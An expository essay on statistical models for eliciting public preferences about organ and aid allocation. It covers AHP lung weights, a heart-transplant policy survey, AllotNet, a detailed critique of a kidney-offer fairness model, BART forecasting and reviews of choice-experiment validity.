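The United States already uses public input to help allocate lungs. Each candidate's composite allocation score is a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. The weights draw on the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which matters more for prioritising a candidate if all else is equal. According to the official description, anyone can take part.

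In Saaty's standard method, people also say how many times more important one attribute is than another. If someone says urgency is twice as important as benefit, and benefit is three times as important as distance, then urgency should be six times as important as distance. The weights are then 60%, 30% and 10%. If the person instead says urgency is only four times as important as distance, the answers conflict. The method then calculates compromise weights and a measure of how inconsistent the answers are. It has no random utility term, so it doesn't explain why the answers conflict.

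Like the Iranian survey of insurance criteria, this survey asks about attributes without specifying amounts, so the answers depend on the ranges people imagine. For example, they might imagine a donor ten miles away or a thousand miles away.

### Means and ends

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object to asking people to compare patients or attributes, arguing that both kinds of question confuse means with ends. Prioritising certain patients is a means, and the ends are results such as fewer deaths and fairer access. Someone who puts the sickest patients first probably wants to save as many lives as possible, but if many of those patients die soon after a transplant, that rule could lead to more deaths. Respondents can't be expected to foresee this, but a simulation can estimate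 it. Zilberstein and colleagues credit the distinction to a 2015 paper on kidney exchange by Dickerson and Sandholm.

Their own survey compares versions of the whole heart-transplant system. In one question, the second option has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and 0.7 more years of life gained per donor heart, but 55 fewer transplants a year for people from disadvantaged communities. Respondents can choose either option or say the choice is too close to call.

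The method starts with every combination of six positive weights that add up to one. Each answer rules out some combinations, and the algorithm picks the next question to narrow down the rest. If the weights are still not precise enough after 30 questions, a second phase compares the remaining candidates in a way that guarantees an accurate result when the answers are consistent. The 26 people who finished the survey, all from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40.

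The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. They then tested the policy on records of real patients and donors from April to December 2019.

| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
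| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Average miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The new policy achieved 0.95 of the utility possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 0.66 for current policy. A much simpler rule, which gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life, achieved 0.92. Most of the improvement over current policy therefore requires only agreement that years of life matter a great deal, not a detailed survey. The full set of weights mainly helps people from disadvantaged communities, whose transplant rate is 60.8% under the simpler rule.

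As in Freedman's study, the researchers score the policies with the same function they used to design the winner. Nobody designed the current policy to maximise the average preferences of these 26 people, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. The respondents also disagreed more than the average shows. The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients, who are hard to match because of their blood type or antibodies, has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Weights cannot be negative, so a few respondents must have cared about these patients far more than the rest did.

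The researchers tested the weights by asking each person ten more questions. Each person's own fitted weights predicted 76% of their answers, or 80% excluding those that were too close to call. For the 13 people who explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82% of answers, while language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79%. Overall accuracy rose to 91% when the researchers also accepted predictions that were wrong by no more than 0.1 units of utility, so most of the misses were close calls. Either logit errors or unsettled weights could produce this pattern, as in Boerstler and colleagues' experiments.

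Asking about outcomes solves one of the problems that Flanigan and Si found with pairwise comparisons. A person who wants 55% of kidneys to go to the young can choose a system with that result. But the objection to comparing patients goes too far if it implies that only totals matter. Some people may think that a patient who has waited seven years has earned the next kidney, whatever the effect on the averages. They value respecting the queue for its own sake, and none of the six outcomes includes that. A survey about outcomes also depends on its designers' views about which outcomes to include.

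### From a moral ranking to a queue for aid

The link between values and results can also break down after the survey. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households get humanitarian aid first. The model is meant to learn from Allot, a survey in six languages in which each participant works through 27 dilemmas about sharing a budget that is too small. Allot scores every option on seven ethical criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until 2030 so that participants do not learn how the survey works.

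AllotNet contains eight sets of weights. A small neural network, the gate, looks at a participant's context, such as language, country and response times, and decides how much each set should count for that person. Leaving aside a small correction, the utility of option a is

u_a = Σ g_k (x_a·B_k)

where B_k is the kth set of weights and g_k is its share. The usual logit formula then gives the choice probabilities.

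Nowak describes the gate as a latent class model. However, such a model calculates a probability for each class and then averages the probabilities, while AllotNet averages the weights and then calculates a single probability. In the earlier example, half the public values a year's waiting at 1.1 points and half at 2.5. A latent class model gives Patient A 51% of the choices. If the gate cannot distinguish the two halves, AllotNet uses the average value of 1.8 and gives Patient A 62%. The difference disappears when the gate can identify each person's class with confidence.

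All the participants in Nowak's test were synthetic. A program generated 5.6 million survey sessions from eight invented moral types, each with its own weights and temperature. AllotNet recovered the overall ranking of the seven criteria exactly and sorted the simulated participants into their types fairly well. It passed all 16 checks Nowak set in advance, although Nowak says two of them were weaker than their titles suggest.

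This is a useful test of the software, because no survey of real people comes with the right answers. But the program generated choices with the Gumbel errors that the logit assumes, and used as many types as the model has sets of weights. The results therefore don't show what real people value, or how well AllotNet would handle people who choose in some other way. Before the launch, Allot had collected only 206 responses, all from internal testing. For the smaller sample that Nowak expects from the real study, the plan is to compare AllotNet with a Bayesian mixed logit.

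AllotNet also estimates weights for how much participants favour their own group, then sets them to zero before ranking households. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions for a similar purpose. Nowak's approach has the advantage of measuring the bias first, so the analyst can see what the adjustment removes.

The final step is a planner that spends a fixed budget, ranking possible aid packages by how much need they would meet per dollar. In a simulation with 400,000 households and $12 million, only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores received aid. One household ranked 281st on moral score and lacked 97% of the money it needed for basic expenses, but it got nothing because helping it was expensive. Another ranked 221,544th and lacked less than 6%, but it received aid because closing that gap for three months cost only about $40.

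Large households in particular lose out. Among the top 1,000 households, those that received no aid had typical monthly needs of $163, compared with $105 for those that did. The planner's formula gives equal value to meeting the same share of need for a household of eight and a household of two, although the larger one costs more to help. Multiplying the benefit by the number of people would change the order of the queue. Whether to do so is a moral question at least as important as the weights on the seven criteria, and AllotNet builds the answer into the planner's formula without asking the participants.

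## A survey of fairness criteria for a kidney-offer prediction tool

Surgeons can decline a kidney on a patient's behalf, and they decline most offers. Declining makes sense if a better kidney is likely to come soon and the patient can safely wait. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) runs DonorNet, the software that shows kidney offers to US transplant teams. It built a tool that, according to UNOS's *Available now* (2023), estimates how long similar patients will wait for the next good-quality kidney and how likely this patient is to die in the meantime. Fifteen transplant programmes tried the tool in 2022, and UNOS's *Predictive analytics* reports that their acceptance rate for offers viewed on the mobile app rose from 16.8% to 19.7%. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance*, 53 transplant professionals agreed more with one another and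 felt more confident when they had such predictions.

The tool can affect who gets a kidney even though it doesn't rank patients, because a long predicted wait or a high risk of death is a reason to accept an offer. Telukunta and colleagues, one of whom works at UNOS, asked members of the public whether the predictions treat different groups fairly. Several definitions of a fair prediction conflict with one another, and the researchers used a logit model to represent people who are unsure how to weigh them. The ambiguous preferences in this study are about how to judge a tool, not which patient to choose.

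### What the participants rated

The researchers recruited 85 people through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, in December 2023. Two failed the attention checks, which left 83. Each participant saw ten cases, each with one real donor and ten real candidates. A table listed each candidate's age, race, gender, expected survival after a transplant and distance from the hospital, along with the tool's two predictions and the surgeon's decision.

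Participants then rated the tool's fairness from 1 (completely unfair) to 7 (completely fair) in three comparisons: older and younger patients, women and men, and Black and non-Black patients. The survey took 20 minutes on average, so people spent at most two minutes on average reading each table and giving three ratings.

A low rating is ambiguous. In the case with the 43-year-old and 72-year-old women, the two candidates under 50 each had a predicted wait of six months, and the eight older ones had predicted waits of 10 to 33 months. A participant might give this a 2 because the tool seems biased, or because the forecast seems accurate but the queue itself is unfair to older people.

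The ratings may also apply to an outdated version of the tool. UNOS's *Now available* (2024) reports that an update in December 2023, the month of the survey, lengthened the predicted wait for most offers.

### Three definitions of a fair prediction

Telukunta and colleagues compare groups using three criteria.

| Criterion | What should be the same in both groups | Among which patients |
|---|---|---|
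| Independence | The spread of predictions | All patients |
| Separation | The spread of predictions | Patients for whom surgeons made the same decision |
| Sufficiency | The chance that the surgeon accepts the kidney | Patients with the same predictions |

A tool usually cannot meet all three criteria. Suppose surgeons accept kidneys more often for younger patients than for older ones. If the tool met both independence (the two groups have the same distribution of predictions) and sufficiency (patients with the same prediction have the same chance of acceptance in either group), the two groups would have equal acceptance rates. Their rates differ, so the tool must fail at least one of these two criteria.

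*Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan, 2020) had already adapted the three criteria to tools that predict a quantity instead of a category. Its versions of separation and sufficiency use the outcome the tool is trying to predict, which here would be the patient's actual wait or death. Telukunta and colleagues use the surgeon's decision instead. With their version, if surgeons unfairly pass over older patients, both criteria accept those decisions as the standard. A perfectly accurate tool would also fail separation if, among the patients whose surgeons declined the offer, the older ones were more likely to die.

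The tool is almost certain to fail independence for age, because its model of the risk of death uses age as an input. Its model of waiting time also depends on age, through the expected-survival score.

The researchers measure each failure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If surgeons accept kidneys for 20% of younger patients and 10% of older patients with the same predictions, the divergence is 0.2 × log(2) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9), or about 0.04.

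A single case has too little data to measure this well. In the example above, only one of the ten candidates received the kidney, so we cannot compare older and younger recipients.

### From three scores to one rating

The model turns the divergences into a predicted rating in six steps:

1. Calculate the three fairness scores for a case, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃. Each is the divergence for one criterion.
2. Rescale each score to lie between 0 and 1, using the largest and smallest of the three: φ̄ = (φ_max − φ) / (φ_max − φ_min).
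3. Take the weighted average ψ = β₁φ̄₁ + β₂φ̄₂ + β₃φ̄₃. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. A ψ near 0 should mean that the person considers the tool fair, and a ψ near 1 that they consider it unfair.
4. Allow for uncertainty by replacing ψ with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its mean is ψ and its variance is ψ(1 − ψ)/(c + 1), so a higher c means a more certain person.
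5. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, with the lowest part for a rating of 7 and the highest for a rating of 1. The utility of each rating, u, is the probability that the Beta distribution gives to its part.
6. Apply the logit formula, P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σ exp(λuⱼ), and predict the rating with the highest probability.

The parameter λ multiplies utility, so it is a sensitivity, although Telukunta and colleagues call it a temperature. The utilities are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, which limits how consistently a modeled person can rate the tool at a given λ. Someone certain that the tool deserves a 5 has a utility of 1 for that rating and 0 for the other six. They give a 5 with probability e^λ/(e^λ + 6), which is 31% when λ is 1 and 96% when λ is 5.

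In principle, each participant has their own weights, but the researchers estimate one set for everybody. Their algorithm starts with random weights, predicts a rating for each case and calculates the average squared difference from the participants' ratings. It then moves the weights in the direction that should reduce this difference, adjusts them to keep them valid, and repeats the process 100 times.

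### The weights and the verdicts

| Comparison | Scores: independence, separation, sufficiency | Weights: independence, separation, sufficiency | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.09, 0.30, 0.01 | 0.29, 0.31, 0.40 | 7 |
| Race | 0.13, 0.23, 0.02 | 0.14, 0.44, 0.42 | 7 |
| Age | 4.10, 3.66, 1.08 | 0.27, 0.39, 0.34 | 1 |

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that participants strongly prefer separation and sufficiency, and find the tool completely fair by gender and race but completely unfair by age. The researchers infer from the low weight on independence for race that participants understood how surgeons use the predictions.

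The preference for separation and sufficiency is strong only for race. Together they get 71% of the weight for gender, 73% for age and 86% for race, compared with the 67% they would get if people cared about all three criteria equally. There are no standard errors, so even the figure for race could differ from 67% only by chance. Participants never saw the three criteria, so the weights are an interpretation of their ratings.

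### Do the verdicts follow from the formulas?

The rescaling in step 2 appears backwards. It turns the largest divergence into 0 and the smallest into 1, although a ψ of 0 is supposed to mean the tool is fair. For gender, separation has the largest divergence and becomes 0, sufficiency becomes 1, and independence becomes (0.30 − 0.09)/0.29 = 0.72. The weighted average is then 0.29 × 0.72 + 0.40 = 0.61, which falls in the range for a rating of 3.

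The table below shows this calculation for all three comparisons, first with the rescaling, then with the rescaling reversed, and then without rescaling. We assume a narrow Beta distribution, so the predicted rating is the one whose range contains ψ.

| Comparison | Formula as published | Rescaling reversed | No rescaling | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ψ = 0.61, rating 3 | ψ = 0.39, rating 5 | ψ = 0.12, rating 7 | 7 |
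| Race | ψ = 0.49, rating 4 | ψ = 0.51, rating 4 | ψ = 0.13, rating 7 | 7 |
| Age | ψ = 0.40, rating 5 | ψ = 0.60, rating 3 | ψ = 2.90, rating 1 if capped at ψ = 1 | 1 |

The published formula gives the tool its highest fairness rating for age, where the divergences are by far the largest. Reversing the formula puts the comparisons in a more sensible order but still doesn't produce the published ratings of 7, 7 and 1. A wider Beta distribution would push the predictions towards 1 or 7, but no width gives those ratings with either version of the formula.

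The model rescales each case separately, so a calculation from the overall scores is only a rough check. But rescaling always makes one score in a case 0 and another 1. Since every weight for gender is at least 0.29, ψ must lie between 0.29 and 0.71 in every case, and a narrow distribution would never give a rating below 3 or above 5.

Rescaling within a case also loses information about how large each divergence is. A divergence of 4.10 for age and one of 0.30 for gender get the same value because each is the largest of the three values in its case. Steinberg and colleagues avoid this with a fixed scale, on which 0 means the tool meets the criterion perfectly and 1 means it is as unfair as possible.

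The published ratings match the calculation without rescaling, and the formula Telukunta and colleagues give for adjusting the weights also uses the original scores, so they may have fitted the model without step 2. If they did, the verdict on age is probably very weak evidence about the participants. All three overall scores for age are above 1, so any set of weights would produce a rating of 1, even if most people had rated the tool 6.

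The participants' average ratings would settle this, but the published results give only the model's ratings. The researchers say people find the tool unfair and distrust it, so they advise UNOS to explain to the public why predictions differ by age. That advice may be sensible anyway, but the rating of 1 is poor evidence of public distrust. Two verdicts of "completely fair" are also hard to reconcile with the research group's own summary, Missouri S&T's *Bridging Algorithmic Fairness and Human Perception in AI for Transplant*, which describes a survey of 85 people on Prolific, many of whom felt that outcomes were unfair even when the model met technical standards.

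### What λ and c do

λ has no effect on the predicted rating, because the logit formula always gives the highest probability to the rating with the highest utility. It affects only the steps by which the algorithm adjusts the weights. Very high values of λ can make these steps so small that the weights hardly move when one rating is clearly ahead.

The value of c matters more. If ψ is 0.39 and c is 20, the predicted rating is 5. If c is 2, the curve is highest near zero and the predicted rating is 7. Telukunta and colleagues do not report either parameter or estimate them from the ratings, so they assume a level of ambiguity rather than measure it.

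The algorithm also treats part of the Beta formula as constant when it calculates how a change in ψ affects the utilities, but that part is constant only at ψ = ½. At other values, the calculated step can be too large, too small, or in the wrong direction.

### In what sense is this a mixed logit?

Telukunta and colleagues describe their model as a mixed logit. A mixed logit averages the logit formula over a distribution of weights, but their model uses one set of weights and puts the average inside the formula, in the utilities.

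The difference affects what the model implies about unsettled people. Suppose someone's judgement of a case varies, and the Beta distribution gives 60% to a rating of 5 and 20% each to 4 and 6. A model that mixed over the judgements would draw one, apply the logit formula and then average the results:

P(i) = (1 + uᵢ(e^λ − 1)) / (e^λ + 6)

With λ at 5, the mixed version gives a 58% probability of a rating of 5, compared with 68% in the published version. As λ increases, the mixed version approaches 60%, because a person's judgement can still change even if they make no errors. The published version approaches 100%, so in that version the person's unsettled judgement has no effect on their answers once λ is high enough.

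The Beta distribution also has no direct connection to uncertainty about weights. Suppose that on some fixed scale, one case scores 0.5 on all three criteria, and another scores 0, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, ψ is 0.5 for both cases. Changing the weights leaves ψ the same for the first case but can move it anywhere from 0 to 1 for the second. A person with unsettled weights should therefore waver only over the second case, but the Beta distribution has the same variance for both.

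The model is therefore closer to a plain logit with an unusual utility function. It doesn't represent disagreement between participants, and the apparent ambiguity could just as well be error.

### One set of weights for a divided public

In simulations by Telukunta and colleagues, when every participant cared only about independence, the algorithm gave independence about 95% of the weight, which is close to correct. But when each third of the participants cared about a different criterion, the criterion given the most weight changed from one run to the next. The researchers explain that without a clear majority, several different sets of weights fit about equally well.

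A real public could easily be split this way, and the algorithm would still produce one set of weights, which could depend on the random starting point. The survey estimates also started from random weights, and the researchers do not say whether other starts gave the same result. The nearly even weights for gender could mean that everyone cares about all three criteria, that the public is divided, or that the data barely moved the weights.

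In a third simulation, the participants had random weights, and the predictions improved within 50 rounds. The researchers take this as support for the mixed-logit framework. But good predictions do not show that the weights are right, because many sets of weights give the same rating.

### The same public and another tool

An earlier study from the group, *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (Telukunta, Rao and colleagues, 2024), gives some idea of how stable such weights are. Participants were asked about a tool that predicts how likely a surgeon is to accept a kidney for a particular patient. Both this study and the 2025 study recruited 85 people on Prolific in December 2023 and report identical demographic figures, so the participants were probably the same. The 2024 study excluded two people who failed attention checks and eight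 who had technical problems, which probably explains why the 2025 study keeps 83 people but fits its model to only 75.

The earlier study used six criteria, all based on whether the tool predicted acceptance and whether the surgeon accepted.

| Criterion | What should be equal across groups | Weight for age | Weight for gender | Weight for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of patients with a predicted acceptance | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
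| Calibration | Share of predicted acceptances that were right | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy equality | Share of all predictions that were right | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of real acceptances that the tool predicted | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | Share of real refusals that the tool predicted as acceptances | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Overall misclassification rate | Share of real acceptances that the tool predicted as refusals | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

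Statistical parity is a form of independence, and calibration is close to sufficiency. Calibration had a weight between 0 and 0.10 in the earlier study, well below the one sixth an even split would give, while sufficiency had a weight of 0.34 to 0.42 in the later study. For race, statistical parity had the second-highest of six weights in the earlier study, but independence had the lowest of three in the later one. People might judge the two tools by different standards, but the weights could also have changed because the model changed.

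The 2024 model's scores can be negative, so unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out. The last criterion in the table is the reverse of equal opportunity. If the tool predicts 70% of real acceptances in one group, it misses the other 30%. Dividing all the weight equally between these two criteria would therefore make any tool look perfectly fair. The algorithm also failed to converge properly when it started from equal weights, but converged from random ones.

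Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares most about accuracy equality, on which the tool did well, and hardly at all about equal opportunity, on which it did badly. But a similar result could arise if participants thought the tool seemed fine and rated every case 6, because the algorithm can match high ratings only by putting weight on the criteria the tool meets. This earlier version is better in one respect, because it predicts a probability for each of the seven ratings, so λ affects how well the model fits.

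### What a full mixed logit would need

A full mixed logit would give each participant their own weights and fit them to all ten of their ratings for a comparison, such as older versus younger patients. A Dirichlet would be a natural mixing distribution because it produces positive weights that sum to one. A latent class model would better suit the population divided into thirds.

An ordered logit is the appropriate model for the ratings themselves. It assumes that a person's judgement of fairness has to pass a series of thresholds to reach 2, 3 and so on up to 7. The thresholds should vary between people, since one person's 5 may be another's 6. Otherwise, differences in how generously people rate could be misinterpreted as differences in their values.

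The fairness scores would need a fixed scale, like the one Steinberg and colleagues use. With that scale and weights that sum to one, the analyst could estimate λ, which is impossible in an ordinary logit. A low λ could still mean either that people answered carelessly or that they judged the tool by something other than these three criteria.

Better cases would help as much as a better model. If a case that does badly on one criterion usually does badly on the others, we cannot tell from the ratings which criterion people care about. A new survey should include some cases in which the criteria conflict and others in which they agree. It should also show a few of each kind twice, because people who haven't settled how much weight to give each criterion should change their ratings mainly where the criteria conflict.

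A simpler first check, using the existing data, is whether people gave lower ratings to the cases with worse scores. If they did not, there is little for the weights on the three criteria to explain.

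## Observed behaviour: do the models predict real choices?

A model can fit survey answers well and still be wrong about what people do. The logit owes much of its reputation to a forecast that was tested against real choices. In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was building BART, an electric rail system, and the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team used a logit model and predicted 6.3%. In 1975, with the system running, the actual share was 6.2%.

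### Forecasting a railway nobody had used

The official forecast relied loosely on a gravity model, which assumes that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. Such a model is of little use for predicting demand for a new kind of transport. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the team studied individual travellers instead. It surveyed them in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed people again in 1975.

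*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Kenneth Train, 1977) describes the model, a plain logit fitted to 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. Utility depended on cost relative to wages, on minutes spent riding, walking and waiting, and on the household's cars and drivers. The fitted weights made an hour of walking as bad as losing 2.4 hours' pay, and an hour on a bus as bad as losing 0.9 hours' pay.

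The team added BART by describing it in the same terms, as a number of minutes, transfers and cents. For everything the model left out, such as comfort, they assumed BART was like the bus. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) then let them calculate the new shares without data on BART passengers.

| Way of getting to work | Full forecast | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual, leaving out those who walked to BART |
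|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The famous figures are in the last two columns, which match McFadden's to the decimal in every row. The full forecast for BART was 12.3%, nearly twice the actual share. The model predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to a BART station, but only 0.6%, or four people, did. Train removed that option, and those four people, to see how well the model predicted everything else. This is a sensible way to look for the source of the error, but nobody could have known to do it before the system opened. The close match is also partly luck. The 6.2% is about 39 commuters, so sampling error alone could move it by almost two percentage points either way.

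McFadden concedes that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons", because the team had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus.

Train examined IIA as one possible cause of the error, because BART resembles the bus much as the red bus resembles the blue one. The plain logit overpredicted the use of public transport by 37%. Two models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. Train concluded that IIA was not a primary cause, although the better of the two removed about two fifths of the error.

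Another suspected cause was some unrecorded drawback of walking to BART. When Train refitted the model to data from after the opening, walking to BART was clearly less attractive than walking to a bus with the same times and costs, but people didn't seem to mind each minute of the walk more than they did for a bus. The walking times for buses were also too short, because the team had adapted them from a plan for 1980 that included extra bus lines. None of these errors came from commuters being inconsistent, and nobody could have told from the shares whether commuters were.

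### Choosing a hospital for a transplant

*Quality and Consumer Choice in Healthcare* (David Howard, 2006) also fitted a mixed logit to real decisions about kidney transplants, using records of American patients joining hospitals' transplant lists. The decision was where to register, not who should get a kidney. (This is not the Howard who led the Australian organ surveys.) The grant summary on Grantome says the planned hospital attributes were graft survival rate, distance from the patient and past market share.

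Hospitals with a graft-failure rate one standard deviation higher had 6% fewer registrations. Privately insured patients responded more to quality than patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Howard suggests that private insurers consider quality when they decide which hospitals to contract with. If so, part of the weight on quality reflects the insurers' preferences, because they narrowed the list of hospitals before the patient saw it.

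Patients may respond weakly to quality because they don't care much about it or because they don't know about it. *Do Patients Respond to Negative Hospital Quality Information?* helps to separate these explanations by comparing 26 heart, kidney and liver programmes that had to notify their patients of poor performance with 120 whose poor results appeared only in online report cards. Notification made patients six percentage points more likely to register at an additional hospital, a rise of 29%, which implies an increase from about 21% to about 27%. Ignorance therefore explains some of the weak response. Most notified patients still didn't register elsewhere, but that could be because another hospital was hours away or because they trusted their surgeon, rather than because they put little weight on surviving the operation.

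### Do people do what their answers predict?

Some researchers give people a choice survey about a treatment or test and later check whether the same people took it up. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, found eight studies that compared predictions with real choices, and could pool six of them. The choices included vaccination, treatment for tuberculosis and screening for chlamydia. Adding up the results in their table gives:

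| | Took it up | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Survey predicted that they would | 565 | 135 |
| Survey predicted that they would not | 73 | 71 |

The surveys correctly identified 88% of the people who took up the offer and 34% of those who didn't, after allowing for differences between studies. Medical researchers call these figures sensitivity and specificity, but this "sensitivity" is unrelated to λ.

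The predictions were right for 636 of the 844 observations, or 75%. High uptake makes this accuracy look more impressive than it is, since predicting that everybody would accept would have been right for 638. The surveys did contain some information, because 81% of the people predicted to accept did so, while only 51% of those predicted to refuse ended up accepting.

The errors also went in both directions. For health checks in British pharmacies, the survey predicted that 88 of 128 people would accept, and 34 did. For chlamydia screening, it predicted that 90 of 111 would accept, and 107 did. Some studies lost most of their participants before the follow-up. A Dutch survey of parents about hepatitis B vaccination compared predictions with behaviour for only 27% of them, and those who dropped out may have behaved differently.

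*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, a newer review by Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), pooled ten studies. The surveys identified 89% of people who took up an offer and 52% of those who didn't. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from 32% to 72%, so the apparent improvement on earlier results is uncertain. Surveys identified refusals more accurately when they were run in clinics, and when the models allowed preferences and the appeal of doing nothing to vary.

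The best predictions of individual choices come from *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), which studied flu vaccination and bowel-cancer screening and surveyed 1,200 people about each. Its best model predicted about 93% of choices, but only when both λ and the weights could differ between people.

When a survey predicts what the same person does months later, some of the variation between people must be lasting disagreement, as it must when people give the same answers again. Flu vaccination is a favourable case for prediction because it happens every year, so many respondents may have described their habit. *Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?* (2020) includes interviews with people whose survey choices about the flu vaccine differed from what they did. Attitudes, social support, planning and practical barriers helped to explain the difference. A logit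 would wrongly treat someone who wanted the vaccine but never arranged an appointment as having made an error or changed their mind.

### Why allocation surveys have no such test

Researchers can check whether a commuter who says they prefer rail takes the train, or whether a parent who says they want a vaccine takes their child to a clinic. They can't make the same check when a survey asks which patient should get a kidney. The patients are strangers, usually imaginary, and the respondents, such as the 2,051 people in the Australian organ survey, will never allocate a kidney themselves.

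That leaves checks within the survey. Quaife and colleagues cite a count of 112 health choice experiments published in 2015, of which only 49% included any check of internal validity. Such checks can catch careless answers, but they can't show whether a careful answer would change if the choice were real.

We can't assume the error rate from other surveys applies here either. Some of the usual reasons for a gap between answers and actions are absent. For example, people may intend to stop smoking and then give in to a cigarette, but choosing between two strangers involves no such temptation. But Quaife and colleagues also list incomplete preferences as a possible cause, and these are probably more common when the question is new to the respondent. Most people know roughly what they think of walking to a bus stop, but few have had to decide how many years of waiting should make up for a shorter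 life after the transplant.

Telling respondents that their answers will influence a real policy might make them answer as they would act. Quaife and colleagues report that attempts to make choices more consequential have had mixed results in studies of what people would pay for things, where the typical bias ranged from 25% to 300% across reviews.

### Doctors, committees and voters

Doctors' real decisions about scarce care rarely match the survey question. A surgeon who declines a kidney is comparing it with the next kidney the same patient might get. The 72-year-old woman on Telukunta and colleagues' list of ten candidates received the transplant, but this doesn't mean anyone preferred her to the other nine. She may have been ahead of them in the queue, or their surgeons may have declined the kidney. An analyst who treated the outcome as a choice among ten people could infer a preference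 for older patients that nobody holds.

An intensive-care doctor deciding which of two patients gets the only bed faces a choice much closer to those in the survey. Records of such decisions could show what doctors trade off in practice and whether they give similar patients the same priority, but not what the public wants. If the hospital has a guideline, the records might not even show what the doctors want, because doctors who follow the same rule will appear to have the same weights and a high λ, however much they disagree in private.

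The closest thing to a test so far comes from studies of committees. In one study included in Quaife and colleagues' review, Linley and Hughes surveyed 41 past and present members of the committee that advises on new medicines in Wales and compared the results with real decisions. The model predicted 64% of the decisions correctly. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of medicines the committee approved. If it approved two in three, predicting approval every time would have been slightly more accurate.

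Even a high score would have more than one explanation. Members who apply official criteria at work may apply them in the survey too, so the match could show that they know the rules. A committee also reaches one decision after a discussion, whereas each member fills in the survey alone. The ruling may not show that a minority disagreed, or that several members changed their minds during the meeting.

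A referendum on allocation rules would be a real public decision and could show whether a survey correctly predicts which policy wins, but it would reveal little about the weights. Suppose 60% vote for a rule that favours younger patients and those who have waited longest. Some may support the priority for younger patients but oppose the one for waiting time, others the reverse, and others may follow their doctor's or party's recommendation. Researchers could survey voters beforehand and ask them afterwards how they voted, but with only one vote per person, they could not tell firm supporters from waverers.

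### The same weights with a different λ

Even with a good set of real decisions, the choice probabilities might differ from those in the survey when the weights are the same. In the kidney example, people with a λ of 0.5 in the survey would choose Patient A 90% of the time. If their λ in real decisions were 0.1, they would choose Patient A 61% of the time, with the same exchange rates between the criteria. An analyst who compared only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the survey had mismeasured people's values.

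λ could differ in either direction. People may study the records more carefully when a life depends on it, which would raise λ. But a doctor on a ward sees things that the analyst's data leave out, such as how frail a patient looks or whether anyone is at home to help, and these would lower it. Tiredness and a deadline could lower it further.

Quaife and colleagues write that choice models are thought to estimate the relative effects of different factors much more reliably than absolute levels of demand. This is the most important claim for allocation, but health researchers have barely tested it. In the newer review, Zhang and colleagues found that two of the 14 studies calculated exchange rates between attributes and none checked those rates against behaviour.

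The existing tests mostly measure whether surveys predict decisions such as turning up for a vaccination, which depend heavily on the appeal of doing nothing. A choice between two patients has no such option, so the surveys' good record on uptake and poor record on refusals are both weak evidence about whether allocation surveys predict real choices. A direct test would apply Swait and Louviere's method to survey answers and real decisions about patients. It would need many real cases in which the criteria conflict, and the same kind of people in both sets of data, which for now means doctors.

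The effect of an error in λ depends on how the weights are used. If the kidney always goes to the patient with the higher score, the result depends only on the ratios of the weights, so Patient A gets it at any λ above zero. If the recipient is drawn from the fitted probabilities, λ also matters. Patient B would get the kidney 10% of the time with the survey's λ of 0.5, and about 25% of the time with a λ of 0.25. Freedman's tie-breaking scores have the same problem, because the size of their random errors relative to the weights comes from a survey.

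## Machine-learning experiments: training language models on human comparisons

Freedman's kidney algorithm uses fitted scores only to break ties. Chatbot developers rely on them far more heavily. They fit a logit to people's choices between two answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. If the scores don't distinguish error from disagreement, this can affect everything the chatbot writes.

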